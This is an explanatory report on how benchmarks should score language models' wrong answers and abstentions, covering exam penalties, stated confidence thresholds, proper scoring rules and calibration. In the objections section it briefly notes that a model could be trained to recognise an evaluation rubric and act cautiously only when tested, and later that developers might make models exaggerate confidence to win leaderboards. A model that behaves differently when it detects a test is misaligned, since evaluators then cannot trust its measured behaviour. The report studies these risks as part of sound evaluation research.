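The evidence on whether to drop penalties is mixed. In their 2010 paper *Optimal correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests*, María Paz Espinosa and Javier Gardeazabal modelled candidates with different attitudes to risk and favoured fairly high penalties. Such penalties put cautious candidates at a disadvantage, but in their model this effect was small compared with the measurement error from lucky guesses that the penalties prevented.

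Evaluators of language models should be careful about adopting either side's conclusion. An exam board mostly wants to measure knowledge, and a candidate's willingness to guess distorts that measurement. A language model's willingness to guess affects its user, so it is appropriate for a penalty to reflect it, provided that the penalty is close to the harm errors do to that user. The exam evidence still shows that a penalised score mixes knowledge with caution, and that readers can't tell from a single number how much each contributed.

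### Exam scoring applied to language models

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models on multiple-choice questions under several scoring schemes from education. The questions came from three benchmarks, with 1,000 each from ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). One scheme let models abstain and used the exam penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer, where k is the number of answer choices.

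The researchers compared the ranking under each scheme with the ranking by accuracy. To find out how much rankings move for trivial reasons, they also reworded the instructions, shuffled the options, and labelled the options with numbers in place of letters. These are the rank correlations with ordinary accuracy on ARC, where 1 would mean an identical order:

| Change | Correlation with accuracy ranking |
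|---|---|
| Options labelled with numbers | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Answer marked by stated confidence level | 0.95 |
| Exam penalty, abstention allowed | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Repeated attempts until correct | 0.86 |
| Probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Wrong options eliminated | 0.80 |

The exam penalty changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. This partly supports a fixed penalty, because adopting this one would hardly change existing comparisons. But it also suggests that a penalty this small may not be worth adding to an easy test. ARC is easy for these models. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.980 without the penalty and 0.970 with it, so there are few questions where it could usefully abstain.

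Some of the movement in the ranking came from the change of prompt rather than the subtraction of points. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 28th place on accuracy to 20th under the exam penalty, and its score rose from 0.863 to 0.940. Subtracting points can't raise the score of a fixed set of answers, so the model must have answered more questions correctly when it saw the new prompt. An evaluator who fixes the penalty therefore also needs to fix the prompt's wording.

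Like students, the models also differed in how readily they abstained. Command-R+ abstained most often on all three benchmarks, while most GPT models rarely did. The models abstained more often on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three, which suggests that they could detect difficult questions to some extent.

Scoring with repeated attempts, in which the model is told that it was wrong and tries again, best predicted which models people prefer. The measure of preference was users' votes on models' replies on the website LLM Arena. On SuperGPQA, the median model read 45,695 tokens (pieces of text) with repeated attempts, compared with 1,602 for ordinary accuracy and 1,389 with the exam penalty. These figures support the claim that a fixed penalty needs little computation, but it predicted users' preferences less well than repeated attempts did.

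### Converting a fixed score to another penalty

An objection to all these rules is that a fixed penalty is right only for users whose thresholds are near it. Defenders of a fixed score can reply that a well-known convention does little harm if the evaluator publishes the numbers of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, since readers can then recalculate the ranking with their own penalty.

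For example, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 8 points on the net score, but based on the approximate counts above, they tie at a penalty of about 0.54, or a threshold of about 0.35. The porter, with a penalty of 0.1, should choose Claude Fable 5.1 on questions like these. The planner, with a penalty of 19, should choose neither, because even Gemini 4 Carbon would score about −28 per hundred questions, while never answering scores 0.

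An F-score published without the counts doesn't allow this. The SimpleQA paper gives the example of a model that answers every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts would need to get only 19% of all questions right to reach about the same F-score. The first model's net score is −40 and the second's is about +14, so models with nearly equal F-scores can differ greatly for a user who cares about errors.

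Even full counts can't show which questions a model would have answered under a different rule, as Ravikumar acknowledges when he recalculates the SimpleQA scores. The models' answers are already fixed, so a new penalty changes what those answers are worth but not which questions the models answered. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining once Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, and nobody could have predicted that from the counts in its first run.

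## The case for stating the score with each question

An evaluator can find out which questions a model would answer under a different penalty by telling the model the penalty and asking again. Recalculating the score can't show this. In a preprint OpenAI published in September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed that ordinary benchmarks state the penalty. They called the stated confidence threshold an explicit confidence target. In their 2026 *Nature* article, they call a test that states its scoring an open rubric and one that doesn't a closed rubric.

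### The wording

The preprint suggests adding an instruction to each question or to the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. The instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. For a threshold of 0, the preprint suggests "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A model given a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 2 would have conflicting instructions, because that penalty makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

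The *Nature* article switched to the reward scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the article's instruction, which starts "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 100t%". A second sentence gives an abstention that same percentage of the credit for a correct answer. When t is 0.75, both sentences contain the figure 75%, so the model has nothing to calculate.

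Other researchers state only the points. In one test, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models that a correct answer would gain 1 point and a wrong one would lose 100, and asked them to maximise the expected reward. To do this, a model has to work out for itself that it should answer only when it is more than about 99% sure.

The preprint credits Wu and colleagues with an earlier version of the idea, which they called "risk-informing" prompts. It goes further by proposing to put the instruction into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. With a threshold of 0.9, a model should submit a fix only if it is more than 90% sure that the fix will pass the tests. OpenAI argues in its post about the preprint that one good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

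### Why state the penalty?

The harm of an error depends on who relies on the answer, as it does for the porter and the planner. The preprint accepts that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but calls this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

If the evaluator keeps the penalty for wrong answers private, the model has to guess it. Suppose the model is 60% sure of the lift's capacity. It should answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 9, but the question reads the same in both cases. A low score may then mean only that the model guessed the penalty wrongly. The preprint compares this to students complaining about an exam with an unspecified penalty for errors, and predicts that language-model developers would find it hard to agree on the right threshold if nobody wrote it down.

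Once the evaluator states the penalty, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to report a probability, since the evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare the shares of correct and wrong answers. Moon points out that a model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

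Stating the threshold also removes a trade-off between tests. In the idealised example used earlier, a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. These are the average scores on the reward scale for three models with fixed cut-offs and one that follows the stated threshold:

| Model | Test with t = 0 | Test with t = 0.5 | Test with t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
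| Fixed cut-off of 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.545 | 0.905 |
| Follows the stated threshold | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.905 |

Each of the first three models does best on one test and loses points on the other two. The last model matches the best of them on every test, which it could not do if the evaluator didn't state the threshold.

These four models have the same knowledge, though. The preprint says only that a single model "may be best across all thresholds", and it's easy to construct a case where none is. Suppose one model gets 60% of questions right and is 60% confident in every answer. Another gets only 50% right, but is fully confident in its right answers and has no confidence in its wrong ones. At a stated threshold of 0, the first model scores 0.6 and the second 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, the first abstains on every question and scores 0.9, while the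 second scores 0.95. Both are calibrated and follow the rule perfectly, but the first wins below a threshold of 0.2 and the second wins above it. Stating the rule keeps models from losing points by misjudging the penalty, but it doesn't determine how much knowledge is worth compared with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that treating the score as a utility is more reasonable once the score is part of the question. I think of this as a claim about requests

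 rather than about harm. Someone who asks for the lift's capacity and adds that a wrong answer costs 9 points has told the model how to weigh a mistake against no answer, and the model can serve that request well or badly. But the stated number may still be wrong for the person asking. If the planner states a penalty of 9 when the real one is 19, a model that answers at 92% confidence follows the rule and still leaves the planner worse off, by about 0.6 points on average.

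### Four models on SimpleQA

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would change a developer's view of the two-answer check described earlier, which reduces errors. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2 and the grader as GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

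| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Same, with check | Score at stated L = 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy but raises every score under the open rubric, so a developer who went by those scores would keep it. Between the left and right halves of the table, the penalty rises from 0 to 1 and the models are also told what it is, so the difference can't be attributed to stating the rule alone.

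The closed-rubric answers make it possible to separate these effects because they don't depend on the penalty and can be rescored with L = 1. Such rescoring produced the check's gain of 7 to 23 points in net score, reported earlier. The penalty alone is therefore enough to reverse the developer's decision, even if it isn't stated to the models.

Stating the penalty had a different effect, which the approximate figures for GPT-5 at L = 1 make clear:

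| GPT-5 at L = 1 | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty unstated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Penalty stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score by about 13 points per hundred questions without the check, but by only about 2 with it. This is probably because the instruction and the check both lead the model to withhold doubtful answers, so using one leaves fewer such answers for the other to prevent. Across the four models, the check added only 3 to 12 points when the models knew the penalty. Developers therefore had, if anything, a stronger reason to adopt the check when the penalty was unstated. The better argument for stating the scoring rule is that it gives a model the chance to adjust before the evaluator compares it with others.

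When the stated penalty L was 0, the researchers used a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The original check would probably have lowered the score, as it did under the closed rubric, because abstaining earns nothing. A system that can read the rule has good reason to switch procedures, which supports stating the rule. But the result at L = 0 isn't evidence that abstaining on disagreement helps at every stated penalty.

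The four models mentioned earlier got their negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9 without the check. Moon notes that they did abstain more as the threshold rose, as they should.

Open rubrics also cost more to run, because the evaluator needs a new set of answers for each stated penalty. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, including $949.52 for Grok 4 and $158.01 for grading. A large developer can afford that, but SimpleQA's answers are only a few words long, and repeating a long software benchmark at four penalties could cost far more.

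### Objections

People rarely tell a chatbot how many points it will lose for an error, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A porter who asks how much a lift can carry, for example, won't state a penalty for a wrong answer. An open-rubric score therefore describes behaviour under instructions that most users never give, which can differ greatly from the model's default behaviour, as it did for GPT-5-mini. A developer could also train a model to recognise the rubric's wording and be careful only when it appears. Choosing the threshold at random would stop the model from memorising a single value, but not from recognising that it was taking a test.

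This objection is weaker where a business controls the instructions. The removal firm could put a threshold of 0.95 in the system message of its planning software, and the planner would never have to think about it. An open-rubric test imitates that product reasonably well, but it's a poor imitation of the porter's conversation with a general chatbot. For conversations like that, evaluators still need to test what the model does when nobody states a penalty.

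Someone also has to choose the threshold. The preprint accepts that the choice may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random" but argues that the grading is still objective because everyone knows the rule. That answers a developer's complaint about unfair treatment, but it doesn't help a buyer much. In the earlier example, the model with more knowledge wins at a stated threshold of 0.1, while the one with better self-knowledge wins at 0.5. Evaluators can report results at several thresholds, but anyone who wants a single ranking must still decide how much weight to give each one.

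Following a stated rule is also a different skill from judging what is at stake. A person who hears about a concert piano and a crew that won't check the plate knows to be careful without hearing a number. A model could score perfectly under open rubrics and still treat the porter and the planner alike when neither states a penalty. Defenders can reply that testing the skills separately makes failures easier to diagnose, and that a model that ignores a stated penalty probably won't act well on one it has to infer. The second claim is plausible but uncertain, because a model might respond better to a description of danger than to an unfamiliar points system.

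The researchers also concede that their three categories ignore the size of an error. Overstating the lift's limit by 5 kilograms would lose as many points as overstating it by 500. They defend the three categories as a practical improvement on two, since three at least leave room for "I don't know".

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) accepts much of the preprint's diagnosis but objects to judging a model by a single reply, because this ignores the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer a 40% chance and another gives it 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, both should abstain if neither gives any other answer more than a 50% chance. They get the same score, although the first model's probabilities are much closer to the truth. Testing at lower thresholds as well would reveal some of the difference.

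### OpenAI's interest and the take-up so far

Kalai, Nachum and Zhang wrote the preprint as OpenAI employees, while Vempala was at Georgia Tech and received support from the US National Science Foundation. OpenAI had something to gain from the proposal. In its post, the company compares an older model that leads on accuracy with a newer one that makes far fewer errors, and says that its latest models hallucinate less. A move away from accuracy would make that improvement easier to see. But in the four-model experiment, at a stated penalty of 1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first both with and without the check, while GPT-5 came second with it and third without it.

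Researchers have used stated penalties in experiments. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offered models 4 points for a correct choice, 0 for abstaining and a loss of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong choice, which gives confidence thresholds for answering of about 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33. The researchers had removed the correct option from every question without telling the models, so no model could earn the 4 points. A model that didn't notice could follow the stated rule and still lose points on every question it answered. Stating the points therefore determines the best decision only given what the model believes, including its belief that the question has a correct answer.

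As of late 2026, no leading laboratory or major leaderboard is known to have made stated penalties its standard way of testing models. Some have adopted parts of the proposal. Epoch AI's prompt for SimpleQA Verified is in effect an open rubric with L = 0, since it includes the information that wrong answers carry no penalty. Artificial Analysis includes a measure of wrong answers in its general ranking, as the preprint recommended for mainstream evaluations, but it uses a fixed formula rather than a range of stated thresholds.

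Developers have a reason to wait for one another before switching to scores with a stated penalty. These scores aren't comparable with years of published accuracy figures, and they usually look worse. A company that switched alone would publish a figure like Gemini 3 Pro's 0.46, rather than its accuracy of 0.71, next to competitors' accuracy scores.

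## The case for asking for probabilities and leaving the threshold to the user

An evaluator who states a penalty has to choose it before the model answers. If the model instead gives a probability with each answer, nobody has to choose a penalty. Suppose it gives the lift's limit as 800 kilograms, with a probability of 90%. The porter, whose threshold is about 0.09, can rely on the answer, and the planner, whose threshold is 0.95, can ignore it. Philosophers of science argued about the same arrangement for scientists in the 1950s.

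### Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make ethical judgments because their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

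Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the required confidence depends on the cost of a mistake, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value, which depends on how probable the hypothesis is and how good or bad each outcome would be.
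2. The cost of wrongly accepting a hypothesis depends on what people do because of it.
3. People use the same hypothesis to decide on different actions, with different costs.
4. No single decision to accept or reject it can therefore suit all of them.
5. One probability can serve them all, because each person can combine it with their own costs.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is free of active virus. That hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, which a physician may want for children and a vet for pet monkeys. To add some figures, suppose the probability is 0.98, the vet needs at least 0.9 and the physician at least 0.999. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, children get a vaccine that isn't safe enough for them, and if the scientist rejects it, the monkeys go without a vaccine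 that was safe enough for them. Jeffrey also rejects always using the strictest standard, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

He allows one alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. A model does this when an evaluator states the penalty with each question. This approach works for the physician and the vet, but a scientific law has too many uses for anyone to list.

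Rudner had already considered the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who settles on a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

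The philosopher Heather Douglas objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities, each needing another to support it. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies that the series soon stops in practice. In its example, pathologists find cancer in 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin and 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin were harmless, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. That figure depends on how the pathologists classified borderline tissue samples. Researchers can find its limits by counting every borderline sample as cancerous and then counting none, without accepting either classification.

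I think this deals with the endless series but doesn't fully answer Rudner's point. Suppose an evaluator checks whether the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. With 100 such answers, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the evaluator can't reliably distinguish 95% from 97%. With 1,000 answers, it is about 0.7 points. The difference between 95% and 97% would matter to the planner but not to the porter. Someone still has to decide how much testing is enough, and that decision depends on the consequences of errors.

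Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), a reprint of a 1960 paper, he argued that scientists can accept hypotheses without relying on their own values. Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, explained that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, illustrates this with Rudner's drug example. A scientist may accept that the drug isn't toxic, plan further tests, and still oppose its general use. Levi agreed that acceptance requires some minimum probability, but denied that the investigator's values must determine it. As Audi notes, Levi left open in his 1960 paper whether the rules of science would set the same minimum for every investigator.

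Levi's view could justify a fixed threshold for what a model should assert, independent of any user's losses. But it doesn't specify what that threshold should be, and even a well-chosen one wouldn't settle whether the planner should send the crew. Jeffrey's proposal is more useful for people who have to act on an answer, even if Levi is right about what scientists believe.

The proposal depends on how precisely the model can communicate. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, partly by considering how they must report their results. If a model may only say "very likely", someone has to decide where "very likely" begins. The planner then can't tell 90% from 97%, although his decision depends on the difference.

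### The Brier score

If a model reports probabilities, the evaluator needs a score that doesn't reward exaggeration. Proper scoring rules give the best expected score for stating the probability one believes. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For a respondent who believes the answer has probability p of being right,

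expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a misreport adds the square of its distance from p to the expected score. For example, if the belief is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

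The squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain distance between q and the outcome, a respondent who was 70% sure would do best to claim certainty. Stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, while stating 100% would give 0.30, which is lower and so better.

Properness holds whatever the user's threshold is, although proper rules differ in how much weight they give to each threshold.

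### One set of probabilities for many users

If a model is calibrated, users can treat its stated probabilities as the real ones, so a user benefits on average from relying on an answer exactly when its stated confidence is above their threshold. A user who knows only the stated confidence can't do better than to apply that threshold.

In a made-up example, a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 98% confidence on 400 of them, 70% on 300, 30% on 200 and 5% on 100. The table gives the total value to the porter, with a penalty of 0.1, and to the planner, with a penalty of 19:

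| What the model does | Porter | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question, without probabilities | 634 | −5,660 |
| Answers only above 50% confidence | 592 | −1,260 |
| Answers only above 95% confidence | 391 | 240 |
| Gives every answer with its probability | 638 | 240 |

Given probabilities, the porter ignores only the answers at 5%, and the planner relies only on those at 98%. Both do at least as well as they would under any of the fixed rules. A model that follows stated penalties would give them the same value, but the evaluator would have to ask the questions again for each penalty. Probabilities require only one set of answers, and users can later change their minds about how bad an error is.

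Calibration on average may still not be enough for a particular user. Half of the answers the model gives with 70% confidence could be about football, where it is right 90% of the time, and half about lifts, where it is right 50% of the time. The model would be calibrated overall, but overconfident for anyone who asks only about lifts.

*U-Calibration: Forecasting for an Unknown Agent* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme, Schneider and Teng, 2023) works out what a forecaster can guarantee without knowing the users' utilities. It considers a user who sees a series of forecasts and always takes the action that would be best if each forecast were accurate. The user's regret is how much worse they do than if they had repeated the single action that turns out best in hindsight. For a model's answers, that action is either always relying on them or never relying on them. The U-calibration error is the largest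 regret any user could have if utilities stay within fixed limits.

They show that calibrated forecasts keep every user's average regret close to zero over a long series, though calibration isn't strictly necessary for this. No method can guarantee that its total calibration error grows as slowly as the square root of the number of forecasts, but total regret under their method grows at most in proportion to that square root. Quadrupling the number of forecasts therefore halves the limit on average regret.

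A good Brier score alone doesn't provide this protection. Suppose a model assigns 100% confidence to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0% to another 500, all wrong. Its Brier score is 0.05, much better than the 0.2475 it would get by assigning its overall accuracy of 45% to every answer. But the planner relies on the first 500 answers and loses 19 × 50 − 450 = 500 points, and would have lost none by ignoring the model. If the model had assigned 90% to those answers, the planner would have ignored them, but the Brier score would have improved only to 0.045.

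Low U-calibration error is still a weak guarantee. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer gives no user any regret, but it doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The planner's utilities also span 20 points, from −19 to 1, so the limit on his regret is about 18 times the porter's. And the method requires the outcome after each forecast, whereas a chatbot rarely receives feedback on whether its answer was right.

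Omniprediction, which Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced in *Omnipredictors* (2021), sets a higher standard. An omnipredictor is a single predictor trained without knowledge of the user's loss function. Once that function is known, a simple conversion of the predictions does almost as well for that loss as the best rule in some chosen class. One such rule might be to rely on answers about football but not on those about lifts. The researchers achieve this through multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups of questions as well as overall. The guarantee covers only the loss functions and rules that the designer included, so it may not cover a user with unusual needs.

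### What calibration error leaves out

Calibration matters, but calibration error alone is not a good measure of how well a model handles uncertainty. The model mentioned earlier that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, publishes calibration error next to accuracy, and most models had errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues examined it. The exam's designers suggest that a high figure may indicate hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues disagree, citing the always-wrong model as a counterexample.

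A defender of probabilities can reply that such a model is harmless to anyone who pays attention to the number, because no user's threshold is below 0%. It is also useless, however, and calibration error doesn't reveal that. The Brier score has the same gap when the evaluator applies it only to a model's confidence in its own answers:

| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
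|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, states 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States 60% every time | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| States 100% when right, 0% when wrong | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always right, states 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first and third models tie on both calibration error and the Brier score, although only the third is useful. A model chooses its answer as well as its probability, so it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a 0% chance that it's correct. A proper scoring rule encourages the model to report an honest probability for whatever answer it gives, but doesn't encourage it to give a good answer.

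Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy removes this loophole. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model's stated confidence is also p, the expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore scores highest by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Researchers have also used this combination as a training reward. The first and last models both score zero under it. This makes sense for users who act on the stated confidence, because they would ignore every answer from either model.

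### How people use stated confidence

These guarantees assume that people act on the probabilities they read. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding doubtful answers may often be better than showing them, particularly to users who disregard low-confidence warnings. They don't cite an experiment on this, but other studies of how people respond to such warnings have found mixed results.

For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, and some of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. So people did respond to warnings, but how much depended on the wording. This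 is awkward for a theory in which only the probability should matter.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence reduced both problems.

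People's decisions may not improve even when they take a stated probability into account. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict incomes with the help of a model. Showing the model's confidence led people to rely on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so they can do better on cases where the model does poorly. Similarly, a warning that the answer about the lift's capacity may be wrong helps the planner only if he can ignore the answer or check it elsewhere.

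These results make it risky to give everyone raw probabilities and assume they will make the best decision. A business can avoid much of the problem by applying the threshold in software. The removal firm's system could hide any answer below 95% confidence, while the porter's app could show almost everything. The threshold would still depend on the use, but the business would set it rather than the reader.

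The philosopher Gerhard Schurz suggests giving conditional advice to people who see the answers directly, and *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* illustrates this with earthquakes. Instead of sounding the all-clear, seismologists who are 95% sure that no major earthquake is coming should tell residents to leave if staying through one would be at least 20 times as bad for them as leaving unnecessarily. A model that is 90% sure of an answer could similarly advise the user to rely on it only if a mistake would do less than nine times as much harm as a correct answer would do good. Whether people would act on this advice better than on a percentage is an empirical question.

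### Respondents who dislike risk

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the respondent wants the best expected score. Suppose an experimenter pays people 1 minus their Brier score. Someone who is 80% sure should state 80% to maximise their average payment. But stating 50% guarantees a payment of 0.75, so a person who dislikes risk will state a probability closer to 50%. If the value of money to them grows with its square root, they do best to state about 74%. A user with a threshold of 75% would then ignore an answer that was worth relying on.

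Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, analyse this problem for a wide range of attitudes to risk. Their results also cover people who have only a range of probabilities in mind and judge each report by its worst case. Under the Brier score, such a person whose range is 60% to 90% would report 60%, the end nearest 50%. For respondents who simply dislike risk, they prove that an experimenter who knows an upper limit on how risk-averse respondents are can design a rule that keeps misreports as small as desired.

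In one standard model of risk aversion, their formula implies that the experimenter can do this by making the payments small. Jeffrey mentions the same remedy for bets, where the stakes should be small compared with the bettor's fortune "but not so small as to bore him".

Boredom isn't a concern with language models, and training that maximises average reward gives them no obvious reason to avoid risk, but their developers may have a reason to seek it. If only first place on a leaderboard brings publicity, a developer whose model is slightly behind could gain by making it state more extreme probabilities. This lowers the model's expected score but gives it a better chance of winning through luck. The problem matters most on short tests, because over thousands of questions the luck largely averages out and the exaggeration still lowers the score.

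## The case for averaging or plotting scores over many thresholds

Once a model has given a probability with each answer, an evaluator can work out how well it would have served a user with any threshold. The evaluator assumes that the user relies on answers whose confidence is at or above the threshold and ignores the rest, then adds up the points. After repeating this for many thresholds, the evaluator can average each model's scores into one number, or plot them so that readers can look up the score at their own threshold.

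### Schervish's theorem

The Brier score is an average over users with different thresholds. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish proved that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of scores at single thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues.

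For a language model, the event is that its answer is right. On the reward scale, a user with threshold t can lose by ignoring a right answer, which costs 1 − t, or by relying on a wrong one, which costs t. The model's stated confidence q affects these losses only by being above or below t. Under any proper rule, apart from constants, the loss is

∫[q to 1] (1 − t) m(t) dt if the answer is right, and

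∫[0 to q] t m(t) dt if it is wrong,

where m(t) is the weight on threshold t and is never negative. When the answer is right, the users who lose are those with thresholds above q, who ignored it. When it is wrong, they are those with thresholds below q, who relied on it.

Any such mixture is proper. If a respondent states the probability they believe, then by their own estimate every user makes the best decision, whatever the threshold, so no other statement can lower the expected loss. Every proper rule is also such a mixture, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof of this for smooth rules. If a respondent believes the probability is t, the expected score must peak at t, so its slope there is zero. This fixes the ratio between the slopes of the scores for right and wrong answers at t. The only number left free at each t is the mixture's weight.

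An evaluator who picks a familiar rule has therefore also decided how much each kind of user counts. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the weights for the Brier score, the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and the less common spherical score. The last three columns show the weights relative to a user with a threshold of 0.5:

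| Rule | m(t), up to a constant | Porter (t ≈ 0.09) | t = 0.5 | Planner (t = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 3.0 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Spherical | 1/(2t² − 2t + 1)^(3/2) | 0.46 | 1 | 0.41 |

### Two even averages that disagree

An evaluator who knows nothing about the users might give every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight. On the reward scale, users with thresholds up to q rely on the answer and get y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Users with higher thresholds ignore the answer and get t. The average is

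∫[0 to q] y dt + ∫[q to 1] t dt = qy + (1 − q²)/2.

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the average can also take the form

(1 + y − (y − q)²)/2.

The squared term is the Brier score, so the result over a whole test is (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2. This is the combination from the previous section that rewards a model for giving its most probable answer and for reporting its confidence honestly. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) derives the Brier part for medical risk predictions, where the model doesn't choose the event, so the score needs no term for correctness.

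On the penalty scale, users who ignore the answer get 0, and those who rely on it get 1 if it is right and lose t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. The average is then

∫[0 to q] (y − (1 − y) t/(1 − t)) dt = q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

An answer given with confidence q scores q if it is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The score for a wrong answer is about −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.4 at 90% and −3.6 at 99%, and it has no lower limit.

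This is the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues published in *BAS* in April 2026. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues behind "risk-informing" prompts.) *BAS* also proves that the score is proper. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), whose slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p.

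Both averages reward honesty and weight every threshold equally, but they can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models give the same ten answers, eight of them right, but one always states 99% confidence and the other always states 50%.

| | Always 99% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.25 |
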